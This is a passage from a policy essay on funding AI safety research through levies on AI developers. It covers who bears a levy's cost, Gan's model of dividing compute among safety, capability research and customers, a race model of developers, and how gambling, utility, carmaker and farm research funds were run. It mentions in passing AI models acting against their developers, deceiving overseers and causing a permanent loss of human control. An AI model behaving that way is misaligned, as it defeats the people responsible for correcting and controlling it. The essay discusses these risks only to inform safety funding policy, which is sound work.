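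This supports a tax on dangerous activity, but not on every chip. A chip tax would discourage the hospital's computation, which creates no risk of catastrophe. A levy on the largest training runs would match the risk more closely, but nobody knows the right rate. When only a handful of companies can build frontier models, a regulator could instead decide case by case which models to allow. Carbon taxes are useful partly because millions of people emit carbon and no regulator could inspect them all.

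Others defend a compute tax as an emergency source of revenue. If AI replaced many workers quickly, governments would lose income tax just as more people needed help. One plan would first raise taxes on consumption, land and corporate profits about as far as they could go, and would tax compute only to cover the remaining gap of a trillion dollars. The tax would be temporary, and the waste it caused would be acceptable if the alternative was a debt crisis. This argument gives little support to a research levy, because a government could take $725 million from general revenue without an emergency tax.

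The best reasons to prefer a levy for research are practical. Faivre and Cen point out that companies and governments already know how to handle taxes, and that Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Reconciliation is meant for measures that affect the budget, so the same bill probably couldn't also require developers to let researchers examine their models.

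A levy to fund safety research should have a low rate and a base that companies have little reason to shrink, so that researchers can plan several years ahead. Revenue is a better base than training computation because companies have less reason to reduce it. A tax meant to prevent dangerous training needs a high rate, and the more training it prevents, the less it raises for research.

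## Who bears the cost: customers, capability research or shareholders

A developer that pays a levy may recover some of the money by charging customers more or paying suppliers less. The rest comes out of profits or research. Similarly, a developer required to contribute compute must take the chips from serving customers or from capability research.

### How a levy divides between buyers and sellers

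In a competitive market, most of a levy falls on the side that is less able to change how much it buys or sells. Suppose a government charges a levy on each hour of chip time. Buyers then pay a little more per hour and sellers keep a little less. For each 1% rise in price, buyers cut their purchases by D percent, and for each 1% fall in what they receive, sellers cut their supply by S percent. The market settles where the two cuts match:

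D × buyers' part of the levy = S × sellers' part of the levy

The two parts add up to the whole levy, so

buyers' share = S / (S + D)

where S is the supply elasticity and D is the demand elasticity, written as a positive number.

If an hour costs $2, the levy is 20 cents, the supply elasticity is 1 and the demand elasticity is 3, buyers bear 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter, of the levy. They pay $2.05, which is 2.5% more, and sellers keep $1.85, which is 7.5% less. The number of hours sold falls by 7.5%. The split is the same whoever sends the money to the government. If the law charged buyers, the sellers' price would fall to $1.85 and buyers would still pay $2.05 in total.

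Demand for AI services may be less elastic than this. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a preliminary estimate of just above one for the short-run price elasticities of language models. With a supply elasticity of 1, customers would bear about half of a levy on those services. Customers with a year to adapt could probably switch more easily and would bear less.

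Supply also responds more to price over time. The stock of chips is nearly fixed over a few months, so S is close to zero and sellers bear almost the whole levy. Buyers are already paying as much as they will for that many chips, so a seller that added the levy to its price would have unsold hours. Over several years, suppliers can build less. If S rose to 9 while D stayed at 3, buyers would bear three quarters of the levy.

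This assumes that prices have risen until demand equals supply. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic says demand exceeds its available compute. The company could therefore charge more and still use all its chips, but it may be keeping prices down to win customers. A levy wouldn't make a price rise any more profitable, though the company could use it as an excuse for one.

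The formula also assumes that no seller can set its own price, which describes frontier developers and chip makers poorly. Suppose a monopolist's cost is $2 per unit and customers buy 10 − p units at a price of p dollars. Its most profitable price is $6. A levy of $1 per unit raises that to $6.50, so customers bear half the levy. If demand instead has a constant elasticity of 3, the most profitable price is 1.5 times cost, and the same levy raises it from $3 to $4.50. Customers then pay more than the whole levy, and the monopolist still loses profit because it sells less. Irwin and colleagues call for economic modelling of how much of a token tax companies would pass on. Without better data on demand, that share could be almost anything.

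Who pays also depends on the type of levy. In the $6 example, a 1% levy on revenue would raise the price by about 1 cent and collect 6 cents per sale, so customers would pay about a sixth of it. A fixed annual fee adds nothing to the cost of another sale, so the monopolist has no reason to change its price and its shareholders pay the full amount.

### How much shareholders could absorb

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers, Tom's Hardware reports. That left 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, or 66 cents after partner fees and marketing, and most of that money went into research. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million over the six months, though the company made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter.

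If Anthropic had kept its prices and spending the same, a 1% revenue levy would have cost it $163 million over the half-year and increased its operating loss by almost a quarter. In the second quarter alone, the levy would have taken about 12% of operating profit. Investors who value the company at over a trillion dollars could easily cover that.

They might find it harder in a downturn. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has fixed commitments to buy compute, while its customers can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. If sales fell, a levy on revenue would fall too, but a levy on compute would not, because the commitments are fixed.

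Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so they would bear part of a compute levy whether it reduced their income as suppliers or Anthropic's profit.

A developer that can't cover a levy by raising prices or finding more money from investors has to cut other spending. Training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill, so research is an obvious candidate for cuts. A levy could therefore slow capability research even if the law didn't mention it. The developer could also cut its own safety research, and the levy would then have to replace that work before it increased the total.

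### Gan's three uses of compute

Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research, and leaves money out of the analysis. His model follows one developer from the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone to an AI that outperforms the best human experts. In the baseline, the developer starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Compute doubles every six months, and the developer reaches that level in 18 months.

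Under Gan's square-root rule, halving the share for capability research slows it to 71% of its former pace and moves the finish from month 18 to month 22. The delay is only four months because compute keeps growing, so a developer running late has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, K, which reduces all later risk:

monthly risk = (risk from existing AI + risk from the month's progress) × e^(−K)

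Existing AI adds risk every month because a model in use has repeated chances to act against its developer's intentions. Progress adds risk because training a stronger model is dangerous however long it takes. Adding 0.69 to K halves both risks. Half of the learning in the baseline needs no dedicated compute, since the developer can study models it has already deployed. Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

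A regulator divides the compute to minimise the probability of a catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI. It must stay within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No stage of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

If the extra safety compute comes from customers, they get less service now but every new capability arrives on time. If it comes from capability research, better models arrive later. The delay gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each stage, but the developer also spends longer exposed to the risk at that stage. In the baseline, the extra preparation outweighs the longer exposure, so taking a percentage point of compute from research reduces risk 25% more than taking it from customers.

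But the delay also means fewer services for customers, because once the developer finishes, it no longer needs chips for capability research and may be able to use them to serve customers. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute into safety after customers have given up as much as the limit allows. Total risk is the sum of the monthly risks. Services are measured in Gan's units, and customers would normally receive 31.3 of them over the 18 months.

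| Source of the compute | Fall in total risk | Services lost | Fall in risk per unit of services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if its chips can serve customers afterwards | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can't | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

If the chips freed when capability research finishes can serve customers immediately, customers will then have 95% of the compute. Delaying that is expensive, so it's cheaper to take the safety compute from customers than to slow capability research. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, customers stay at 45% and slowing capability research is cheaper. The two options cost the same if customers get 63.5% of the compute after the research finishes.

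### Why safety work should come early

Within the 11.5% limit, customers could fund a steady increase in safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8%, which would lower the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51% for the same loss of services. Gan's best customer-funded schedule starts with over a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5% by halfway through the capability gains. A simpler schedule, with 26% in safety research for the first three tenths of the gains and 5% after that, lowers the probability to 52%.

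Early knowledge protects against nearly all future risk. Customers also lose less at the start, when there are fewer chips and the models are weaker. Letting the regulator also slow capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point at this limit.

Part of this result comes from how Gan models learning. In the baseline, learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount, so the developer learns no more from 5% in month 18 than from 5% at the start, despite using eight times as much compute. If learning from dedicated compute grew with the square root of the amount, one of the reasons for starting early would disappear. The schedule also assumes that safety researchers could use a third of a developer's compute immediately, which seems optimistic for such a small field.

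The percentages come from a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%, which means he assumed that safety research works well. If it were a quarter as productive, the probability would be 97.9% without extra safety compute and 96.8% with a steady 14.5% share. If the starting figure is 25% instead of 75%, early spending at the original productivity reduces the risk to about 14%.

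### Assumptions that reverse the answer

The choice between customers and capability research also depends on the assumptions. If the break-even point is above 100%, research is the cheaper source no matter how many of the freed chips customers can use.

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Break-even point | Cheaper source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.5% | Depends on whether freed chips can serve customers |
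| Customers can lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35%, customers with 60% | 46.6% | Customers |
| Research pace barely responds to compute (exponent 0.3 instead of 0.5) | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Research pace is proportional to compute | 41.1% | Customers |
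| 90% of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Extra services lose value faster (exponent 0.25 instead of 0.5) | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Extra services lose value more slowly (exponent 0.75) | 42.9% | Customers |
| Reaching the endpoint takes 36 months | 60.9% | Depends on whether freed chips can serve customers |

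With the other assumptions unchanged, the answer switches to capability research once research has more than 64% of compute. Gan thinks Anthropic is probably above that, because so little of its compute spending goes to paying customers. But the remainder, at least 73%, includes free users. Tom's Hardware excludes them and estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. If 6% of that was safety research, as in Anthropic's sample week, about 62% is left. This is a low estimate, but it includes internal use as well as research, so it is unclear from the accounts whether the company is above 64%.

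The value of extra services may matter even more. If prices reflect what one more unit is worth to customers, Gan's baseline implies a demand elasticity of 2. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity just above 1, at which taking the compute from capability research would lose far less value than taking it from customers. An elasticity of 4 would favour taking it from customers, and nobody has a good long-run estimate.

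Gan's model has no prices, so it can't show how much shareholders lose when developers take compute from customers. Suppose every developer cut its customers' share of compute from 45% to 35.2%, reducing supply by 22%. With a constant demand elasticity of 1.1, prices would rise by 25% and revenue would fall by only 2%, so customers would bear nearly all of the cost. With an elasticity of 2, prices would rise by 13% and revenue would fall by 12%, so shareholders would lose much more. If only one developer had to make the cut, its customers could go elsewhere and its shareholders would probably lose even more.

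### Could a compute levy make AI safer by itself?

Gan's developer follows the regulator's instructions. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, instead model developers that race each other and decide for themselves how much compute to buy. Each divides its compute between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The winner gets a prize if nobody causes a disaster, and everyone loses if somebody does. For each developer:

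performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B are constants that measure how productive the compute is. Safety is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance. The exponents α and β give the returns to compute in each use, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. θ would be low for self-driving cars, since few people will buy one that performs well but isn't safe, and high if more capable models were much harder to control.

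When the developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute raises safety only if θ is below α/β. More expensive compute raises safety only if θ is above it. Multiplying both uses of compute by c shows why, because safety then changes by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

If θβ is greater than α, buying more compute for both performance and safety work makes the system less safe, because the performance gain creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Buying less compute for both makes the system safer.

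The earlier 10% levy on chip time cut purchases by 7.5%, so c is 0.925. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and two developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, which gives an 81% chance that both avoid it. If they cut both uses equally, the levy raises this joint chance to 81.3% when θ is 1.5 and lowers it to 80.7% when θ is 0.5. Real developers could change the balance between the two uses, which would change the size of the effect. Jensen and colleagues found effects in the same direction when they let developers choose.

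A levy of 0.1% would change the joint chance by only about 0.003 percentage points either way. If the supply of chips were fixed, it would have no effect, because sellers would absorb the levy and developers would buy as much compute as before. A small levy would therefore do almost nothing for safety until someone spent the money. With the 10% levy and a θ of 0.5, the funded research would have to make safety compute about 2% more productive to undo the harm, assuming developers didn't respond by doing less safety work themselves.

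This model does not include time, so it could miss one benefit of a levy. Delaying a dangerous AI model would give researchers more time to prepare, which is the main advantage of slowing capability research in Gan's model. Compute is also the only input, so developers can't respond by hiring more people. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them. They also note that there is much less evidence on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. Without a measured θ for frontier models, even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

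An uneven levy can have larger effects, because exempting one developer works like a subsidy. If safety gets much harder as performance improves, subsidising the weaker competitor makes the race closer and encourages both to cut corners on safety. In one example, subsidising no one was safest when θ was high. Exempting smaller developers could therefore reduce safety if they were close enough to the leaders to compete, though exempting a university group that isn't in the race wouldn't have this effect.

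In his summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look "especially promising". He thinks it would probably be much better to make a tax or subsidy depend on what developers do, for example by giving a discount to those that pass a safety audit. A government could refund half of a levy to developers that passed, but the refund's usefulness would depend on the quality of the audit.

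## How other industries have paid for public-interest research

The rules for spending a levy matter at least as much as the choice of what to tax. Utilities, carmakers, farmers and bookmakers have paid into common research funds, some for decades. They faced free riding and arguments about who should pick the projects, and AI developers probably would too.

### The limits of earmarking

Legislatures often earmark a levy, reserving the revenue for one purpose. Earmarking lets payers see what their money funds and gives researchers some protection from the yearly competition for general government funds, but it doesn't guarantee a research budget.

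The US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only when Congress appropriates it. Congress can appropriate a levy's revenue indefinitely in the law that creates the levy, but it often decides year by year instead. In 1983 nuclear utilities began paying a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a fund for the disposal of their waste. By the time a court ruling ended the fee in 2014, the fund held more than $30 billion and the country still had no permanent repository. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 would also have required regulators to get the legislature's approval before spending developers' fees.

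A levy may displace other funding. Suppose a government spends $80 million a year on AI safety research from general taxation, and a new levy adds $100 million. If the finance ministry then cuts the old budget by $60 million, researchers get $120 million instead of $180 million, and only 40% of the levy is additional. A legislature can make the levy conditional on keeping up the old budget, as Congress does for the fees that drug companies pay towards reviews of their products. But it can't stop philanthropists from cutting their funding, and some might decide that a levy had freed them to support other causes.

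An earmark also makes the research budget rise and fall with the levy's base. Researchers would lose money in a slump even if AI had become no safer, and in a boom they might get more than they could spend sensibly.

Companies that pay for research usually expect a say in it. Their advice is useful because they know the technology, but they have little reason to choose projects that could embarrass them or lead to stricter rules. Four existing funds give payers very different amounts of control.

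| Fund | Who pays | Rate | Yearly sum | Who chooses the research | Main weaknesses or complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British gambling levy | Licensed gambling operators | Mostly 0.1–1.1% of stakes minus winnings | Just under £120 million in the first year, including about £22 million for research | Mainly a public research funder | Researchers' past ties to industry |
| Electric Power Research Institute | Member utilities, through customers' bills | Membership dues, with no legal rate | $270 million in 1982 | The institute, with advice from industry committees | Non-members, and a drift to short-term work |
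| Health Effects Institute | The US government and carmakers, about half each | Agreed contributions | Roughly $10 million in core funding in the late 2010s | An independent committee | Small size and dependence on grants |
| Australian farm levies | Farmers, with public matching | Varies by product, about 1% for most grain | More than A$200 million of public money around 2010, plus the levies | Research corporations set up for each industry | Public money for research that farmers might have funded anyway |

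### Why Britain gave up on gambling donations

The Gambling Act 2005 let British ministers charge gambling operators a levy for work on gambling harm, but no government did so for almost twenty years. Instead the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, required operators to donate something every year as a condition of their licence. It could not set the amount, so contributions varied widely, according to the UK government's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy*, published in October 2023.

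A 2018 review by the Gambling Commission found that some recipients of operators' donations had no clear link to research, prevention or treatment of gambling harm. Operators had relabelled these donations as contributions to that work, even though a very small gift to the right charity would have met the Commission's requirement. From 2020 the Commission counted only donations to organisations on an approved list.

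In 2019, after meetings with the culture secretary, five large gambling operators promised to raise their contributions from 0.1% to 1% over four years. The industry's donations grew from around £10 million in 2019 to around £50 million in 2023. This was a success compared with OpenAI's compute pledge, perhaps because the operators promised a simple percentage and ministers were ready to impose a levy if they fell short. The industry's trade body later offered to extend the 1% rate to all its online members, with land-based casinos paying 0.4%.

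Ministers chose the levy anyway, mainly because the amount of money was no longer their only concern. According to the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), many gambling operators still did not pay their fair share, and there was a perception that the industry influenced where the money went. GambleAware, a charity that commissioned treatment and research, received over £46 million of the £53 million that operators gave in 2022–23, so researchers who distrusted its donors had few other places to apply for funding.

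The best evidence of distrust is that some people turned down funding and others avoided gambling research because of it. GambleAware had been giving the National Health Service £1.2 million a year for specialist treatment, but NHS England stopped accepting the money in April 2022 because it came from voluntary industry donations. John McAlaney, a psychologist who studies online gambling, said in Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) that he had good colleagues who would never go near gambling research because of the risk to their reputations.

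None of this proves that donors changed the findings of any study. The campaigner Will Prochaska instead accuses the industry of being comfortable with studies of why certain people get into trouble, but not with studies of its products and advertising. This kind of bias is hard to detect because each study may be sound. AI developers might similarly prefer to fund research on how criminals misuse their models rather than on whether the developers themselves are training new models too quickly.

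### How the gambling levy works

Since April 2025, licensed operators have had to pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is stakes minus winnings. Online operators pay 1.1%, land-based casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%, and other businesses pay as little as 0.1%. Ministers said online operators pay more because some online products have higher rates of problem gambling and land-based businesses have higher costs.

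Two changes to the original plan are relevant to AI. Ministers had meant to exempt operators with a yield under £500,000, but this would have excused about 80% of licence holders, so they exempted only those that would owe £10 or less. They had also planned a separate category for the four largest operators, but dropped it because mergers or sales could soon make it out of date. An AI law that named today's leading developers would have the same problem.

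Operators pay on the previous year's yield, so there is no need to forecast the current year's yield or refund overpayments. This suits a mature industry better than one growing as fast as AI, though researchers would know their budget a year ahead.

The levy was supposed to raise £90–100 million a year, a target that ministers based on the cost of comparable work in other areas of health. They conceded that they didn't have the evidence to work out how much money was needed for gambling research, prevention and treatment. In its first year the levy raised just under £120 million, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*. If it replaced all of the £53 million in donations from 2022–23, the net gain was about £67 million, or 56% of the amount raised. This comparison is crude because it ignores inflation and the one-off payments that operators make when they break the rules.

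Only a fifth of the levy goes to research, while half goes to treatment and 30% to prevention. The research share was £22.1 million for 2025–26, according to *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*, published by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder of research. UKRI runs most of the programme, and a small part of the money goes to the Gambling Commission for questions it needs to answer as a regulator. The money has paid for a centre led by four universities, 32 quick reviews of existing evidence, 19 research partnerships and four policy fellowships. AI safety has no obvious equivalent of treatment clinics, but a levy could easily end up paying for inspections, public education and help for displaced workers before it funded research.

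### Who controls the gambling money

Gambling operators have no seat on the board that oversees the UK's gambling levy. The UK government's *Gambling Levy Programme Board* (2025) lists ten members, all officials, and five of them come from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which is responsible for gambling policy. The board recommends how to divide the money between research, prevention and treatment, while UKRI and the other commissioning bodies choose what to fund. The culture secretary and the Treasury must both consent to the spending, so a minister could still delay it even though the levy is ringfenced.

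Keeping companies off the board didn't end the argument about their influence. In June 2025 UKRI invited bids for the new centre, worth an initial £10 million. The call required partnerships with organisations outside universities and mentioned industry as one type of partner. After complaints, UKRI said it did not require contact with gambling companies and would allow it only for limited periods and specific purposes. By late August it had revised the call seven times.

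Critics also wanted to exclude researchers who had taken the industry's money. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist who had called for a levy in 2014, said that a five-year delay was generally good practice in such fields. McAlaney replied that this would rule out nearly every established scholar, since it was hard to think of one whom GambleAware had never funded. Such a ban would be even harder to apply in AI safety, because many of the most experienced researchers have worked for frontier developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access. A rule that barred researchers from assessing a recent employer would be more practical than one that excluded them from the fund.

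The prevention money caused a similar dispute. LabourList's opinion article *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) complained that officials had turned down newer public-health charities on unspecified grounds while accepting older ones with healthy reserves from years of industry funding. SBC News (2026) reported that the two largest recipients were YGAM and GamCare. Both had earlier run an education programme with £10 million from the industry. They may well have submitted the best bids, since they had staff and a record of delivering services, but they had that record because gambling companies had paid for it.

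Officials added seven groups to the list in November 2026, bringing the total to 40, according to *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026). One of the seven, Gambling with Lives, is a charity set up by bereaved parents that has campaigned for tighter rules on the industry. It is too early to tell whether the levy has produced better research than donations did. So far it has raised more money, and the argument about conflicts of interest has become more public, which is some improvement.

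### The utilities' alternative to a federal tax

The American electricity industry avoided a levy by creating its own research fund. In the 1960s utilities left most research to equipment makers such as General Electric and to the federal government, which concentrated on nuclear power. Joseph Swidler, who chaired the Federal Power Commission, urged the utilities to organise their own long-term research. They set up a council in 1965, but raising money project by project brought in far less than the industry needed, according to EPRI Journal's *EPRI's 20th Anniversary* (1993), the Electric Power Research Institute's own history.

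A blackout across the north-east in November 1965 drew Congress's attention. In 1971 Senators Warren Magnuson and Ernest Hollings introduced a bill for a federal research agency, funded by a small tax on every kilowatt-hour sold. Utilities hated the idea of a federal programme. The senators agreed to suspend the bill for a year, and Shearon Harris, who led the industry's trade association, promised to endorse the federal agency if the utilities had failed to set up an alternative by then.

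Harris later recalled that even then, few executives could see the value of joint research. They wanted to know how soon a million dollars would produce something their customers would notice. But the deadline led the utilities to found the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972. By the end of 1981 it had about 650 sponsors and a planned budget of $270 million for 1982 (EPRI, 1981). That is roughly $900 million in today's money, about 90 times what the AI Safety Fund has raised in total.

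The threat was credible because the bill specified a tax and had a powerful committee chairman's support. The senators also cared more about getting the research done than about who ran it, so the industry had something to gain by acting. The American AI taxes proposed in 2026 don't put developers under the same pressure. Most would fund help for workers, and a developer couldn't avoid them by funding safety research.

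Utilities could also pass on research costs more easily than AI developers can. Most were local monopolies whose prices state regulators controlled, and the regulators' national association supported letting them recover their EPRI dues through customers' bills. Joining therefore cost shareholders very little, and members did not lose customers to non-members. A frontier AI developer that raised its prices to pay for research could lose business to competitors within a week.

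Even so, some utilities continued to free ride. EPRI's sponsors had about 70% of the country's generating capacity in 1981, but the institute made its technical information available to the public on request. If every utility had paid in proportion to its capacity, the sponsors would have paid about $190 million for the same programme instead of $270 million. Membership has since grown, and EnergyTech's *Electric Power Research Institute* puts members' share of US utility revenue at about 90%. An AI fund that covered 70% of the industry would be more fragile, because the missing 30% might be a single developer competing for the lead.

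EPRI's funders influenced what it studied. About 450 industry representatives reviewed its programme and priorities. The institute began with longer-term research but, by its own account, shifted "in a major way" to nearer-term technical problems. It attributed the shift to national priorities, which is plausible after the oil crises of the 1970s, but Harris's sceptical executives had wanted short-term work from the start.

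EPRI's founders recognised that industry committees might overlook the public's priorities, so they created an advisory council of 25 people, including seven state utility regulators. The council could comment on the programme but not change it. An advisory role was probably enough when the public and the utilities both wanted a reliable grid. It would be too weak for research into whether a developer's next model is safe to release, because the developer and the public may want different answers.

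### Carmakers and their regulator as joint sponsors

In 1980, vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which they would jointly fund but not run. The 1977 Clean Air Act amendments had required the companies to test how emissions affected health, but the companies and the EPA didn't trust each other's results. HEI describes what followed as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives then held the talks that led to the institute.

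The EPA and the industry's core sponsors must both approve the board's members. The board then appoints a research committee without asking the sponsors, and that committee chooses projects by competition. A separate committee reviews the results. A carmaker that disliked a project would have to persuade scientists it hadn't appointed, or stop paying and explain why.

Joint funding by the EPA and carmakers helps keep the Health Effects Institute (HEI) impartial, because carmakers would object if the EPA pushed for alarming results, and the EPA would object if carmakers pushed for comforting ones. The institute's best-known test came in the late 1990s, when industry groups attacked the Harvard Six Cities study, which had linked fine-particle pollution to earlier deaths. HEI had an outside team reanalyse the data, and its 2000 report largely confirmed the original findings. An institute funded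 only by industry might have reached the same conclusion, but fewer regulators would have believed it, and carmakers would have been just as suspicious of a reanalysis by the EPA.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is much smaller than EPRI. The EPA gave it $25 million for 2015–2020, or about $5 million a year, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). If the industry matched that, core funding was roughly $10 million a year. HEI had 24 automobile and engine makers as sponsors in 1986, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), so no single company could do much damage by leaving. Losing the EPA could do much damage because it provides about half of the core funding, and its own budget depends on Congress. HEI's *Strategic Research Plan* (2025) gives high priority to flexible budgets because so much around the institute is changing.

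For AI, this funding arrangement suits research that measures risk. Developers and regulators will probably disagree about whether an AI model can deceive its overseers or help someone build a weapon, and both would benefit from an answer they both accept. Government could pay half of a $100 million budget, and five developers could split the rest equally. Each developer would then pay $10 million, so it would have little to gain by leaving.

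HEI could, however, leave the development of cleaner engines to carmakers, who did it largely because emissions rules forced them to. A similar AI institute might find that current methods fail to detect deception but lack the money or access to develop better ones. HEI's scientists could also buy a car or measure the air beside a road, whereas an AI institute would need legal rights to examine unreleased models. Without those rights, any developer could limit the research by refusing access, regardless of the funding rules.

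### Australian farmers and public matching

Australia has funded farm research through compulsory levies since well before its present system began in 1989. A single wheat farmer gains too little from a new variety to pay for breeding it, and can't stop the neighbours from growing it. The government therefore collects a levy on each product and passes the money to one of 15 rural research and development corporations. Grain growers pay about 1% of the value of most crops. Wool growers vote on their rate, and in 2018 they cut it from 2% to 1.5%.

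The government matches what a corporation spends on eligible research, up to 0.5% of the value of the industry's output. An industry that produces A$10 billion a year and charges a 1% levy would raise A$100 million. The government could add up to A$50 million, giving the corporation up to A$150 million to spend. Each corporation's board chooses the projects after consulting farmers and the government.

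Public matching works like the government's conditional offer to the five developers in the earlier example. It can make a project worthwhile for payers who would refuse to cover the full cost.

But matching works only for projects that the payers already value quite highly. Suppose another project costs $100 million, saves developers $20 million and is worth $400 million to the public. If the government covered half the cost, developers would still pay $50 million to save $20 million. The government would have to cover more than 80% before they agreed, and it might as well choose the project itself if it is paying that much.

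Matching can also pay for research that would have happened anyway. In 2011 the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, found that a significant part of the public money for the farm programme, then more than A$200 million a year, had supported research that farmers had good financial reasons to fund themselves. It also thought that the corporations neglected research with wider benefits, such as work on land and water that mattered to several industries. It recommended halving the cap on matching over ten years and creating a new body for the neglected research. Farm groups opposed the cut, and the government rejected it.

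The Commission's estimate of what farmers would have done without public money is uncertain because they have had it for so long. But the incentive the Commission describes is real, and AI developers would have it too. If they could get a subsidy for any safety project, they would start with those that make products more reliable for paying customers. A matching scheme for AI should therefore pay little or nothing towards such work and more towards work that mainly benefits outsiders, which again requires somebody to distinguish between the two.

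### Romer's industry investment boards

In 1993 the economist Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on technology and growth, proposed a compulsory levy that would let companies choose the research it funded. He set out the idea in *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards*, a paper for the Brookings Institution. An industry would ask the government for permission to tax itself. Officials would check that the money was for something the industry as a whole needed but companies would not buy individually. The companies would then vote, and if a large enough majority approved, all of them would have to pay.

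Unusually, the industry could have several investment boards, and each company would choose which one received its payment. Anyone dissatisfied with the existing boards could start another. A company would have to pay, so it would gain nothing by free riding, but it could switch to another board if its current one wasted the money. EPRI's members had no rival institute to switch to, and a government agency doesn't lose its budget when companies find its research useless.

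This design is attractive for shared engineering problems in AI. All five developers in the earlier example would vote to pay for the $100 million project, and none could benefit without paying. Developers might use boards to fund better security against model theft, or shared tools for monitoring AI agents. They know more about these needs than officials do, and they would quickly notice if a board produced something useless.

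The voting rules could still block a good project. Suppose payments and votes are both proportional to revenue, and one developer has half of the industry's revenue while the other four have an eighth each. The large developer would pay $50 million to save $40 million, so it would vote no. The others would each pay $12.5 million to save $40 million. If approval required more than half of the votes, the large developer could defeat the project alone. With one vote per company, the small developers would win four to one, but they could also approve projects that mostly benefited themselves at the large developer's expense.

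A bigger weakness is that only the payers vote. If the project cost $300 million, every developer would vote against it, however much it benefited the public. Romer designed the boards for industries that fail to cooperate on research useful to themselves, but much safety research mainly benefits people outside the industry.

Letting developers choose which board to pay could make the research worse. A board that studies manufacturing methods probably loses a payer because its work is of little use, but a board that tests AI models for danger may lose one because it found something. If five developers paid equal amounts, each would provide a fifth of the money, and a board chosen by two of them would lose half its income if one left. Researchers would know this before they published anything. Developers would have the same influence as voluntary donors, except that withdrawing from a board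 would no longer save them money.

A legislature could keep the useful part of Romer's idea by setting the levy itself and letting developers direct only a minority of it, perhaps 20%. With a $500 million levy, developers could give $100 million to competing boards for tools and security, and an independent committee like HEI's could spend the other $400 million on work that developers would not choose. The split is a guess, but it would be fairly easy to adjust once people saw what each part produced. The legislature could also give the public a vote through consumer groups or insurers, though it would be hard to decide who represented the people a catastrophe might harm.

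### When companies object to paying for speech

Several growers of farm products other than raisins have argued before the US Supreme Court that compulsory payments to industry boards violate the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people support speech they disagree with. The cases concern advertising, but a research fund also publishes things that its payers may dislike.

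In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a mushroom company objected to a federal levy that went mostly towards advertising mushrooms in general, because it wanted to tell customers that its own were better. The Supreme Court sided with the company by six votes to three. Four years earlier, in *Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott*, the Court had allowed a similar charge on California fruit growers because the advertising was part of a wider system that regulated how they sold their crops. Mushroom growers faced no such system, and their levy existed mainly to pay for the advertising.

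In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Court reached the opposite result. Ranchers had to pay $1 for each head of cattle they sold, and some of the money paid for advertisements promoting beef. By six votes to three, the Court held that the advertisements were the government's own speech because Congress and the agriculture secretary controlled the message. Citizens can't refuse to pay for the government's speech just because they disagree with it, and the Court applied the same rule to targeted charges as to general taxes.

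Neither case struck down a levy for research. The mushroom law also allowed spending on research, but the Court objected to the advertising. Paying for experiments is not much like paying for advertising, so a fund that only bought compute or tested models would be fairly safe legally.

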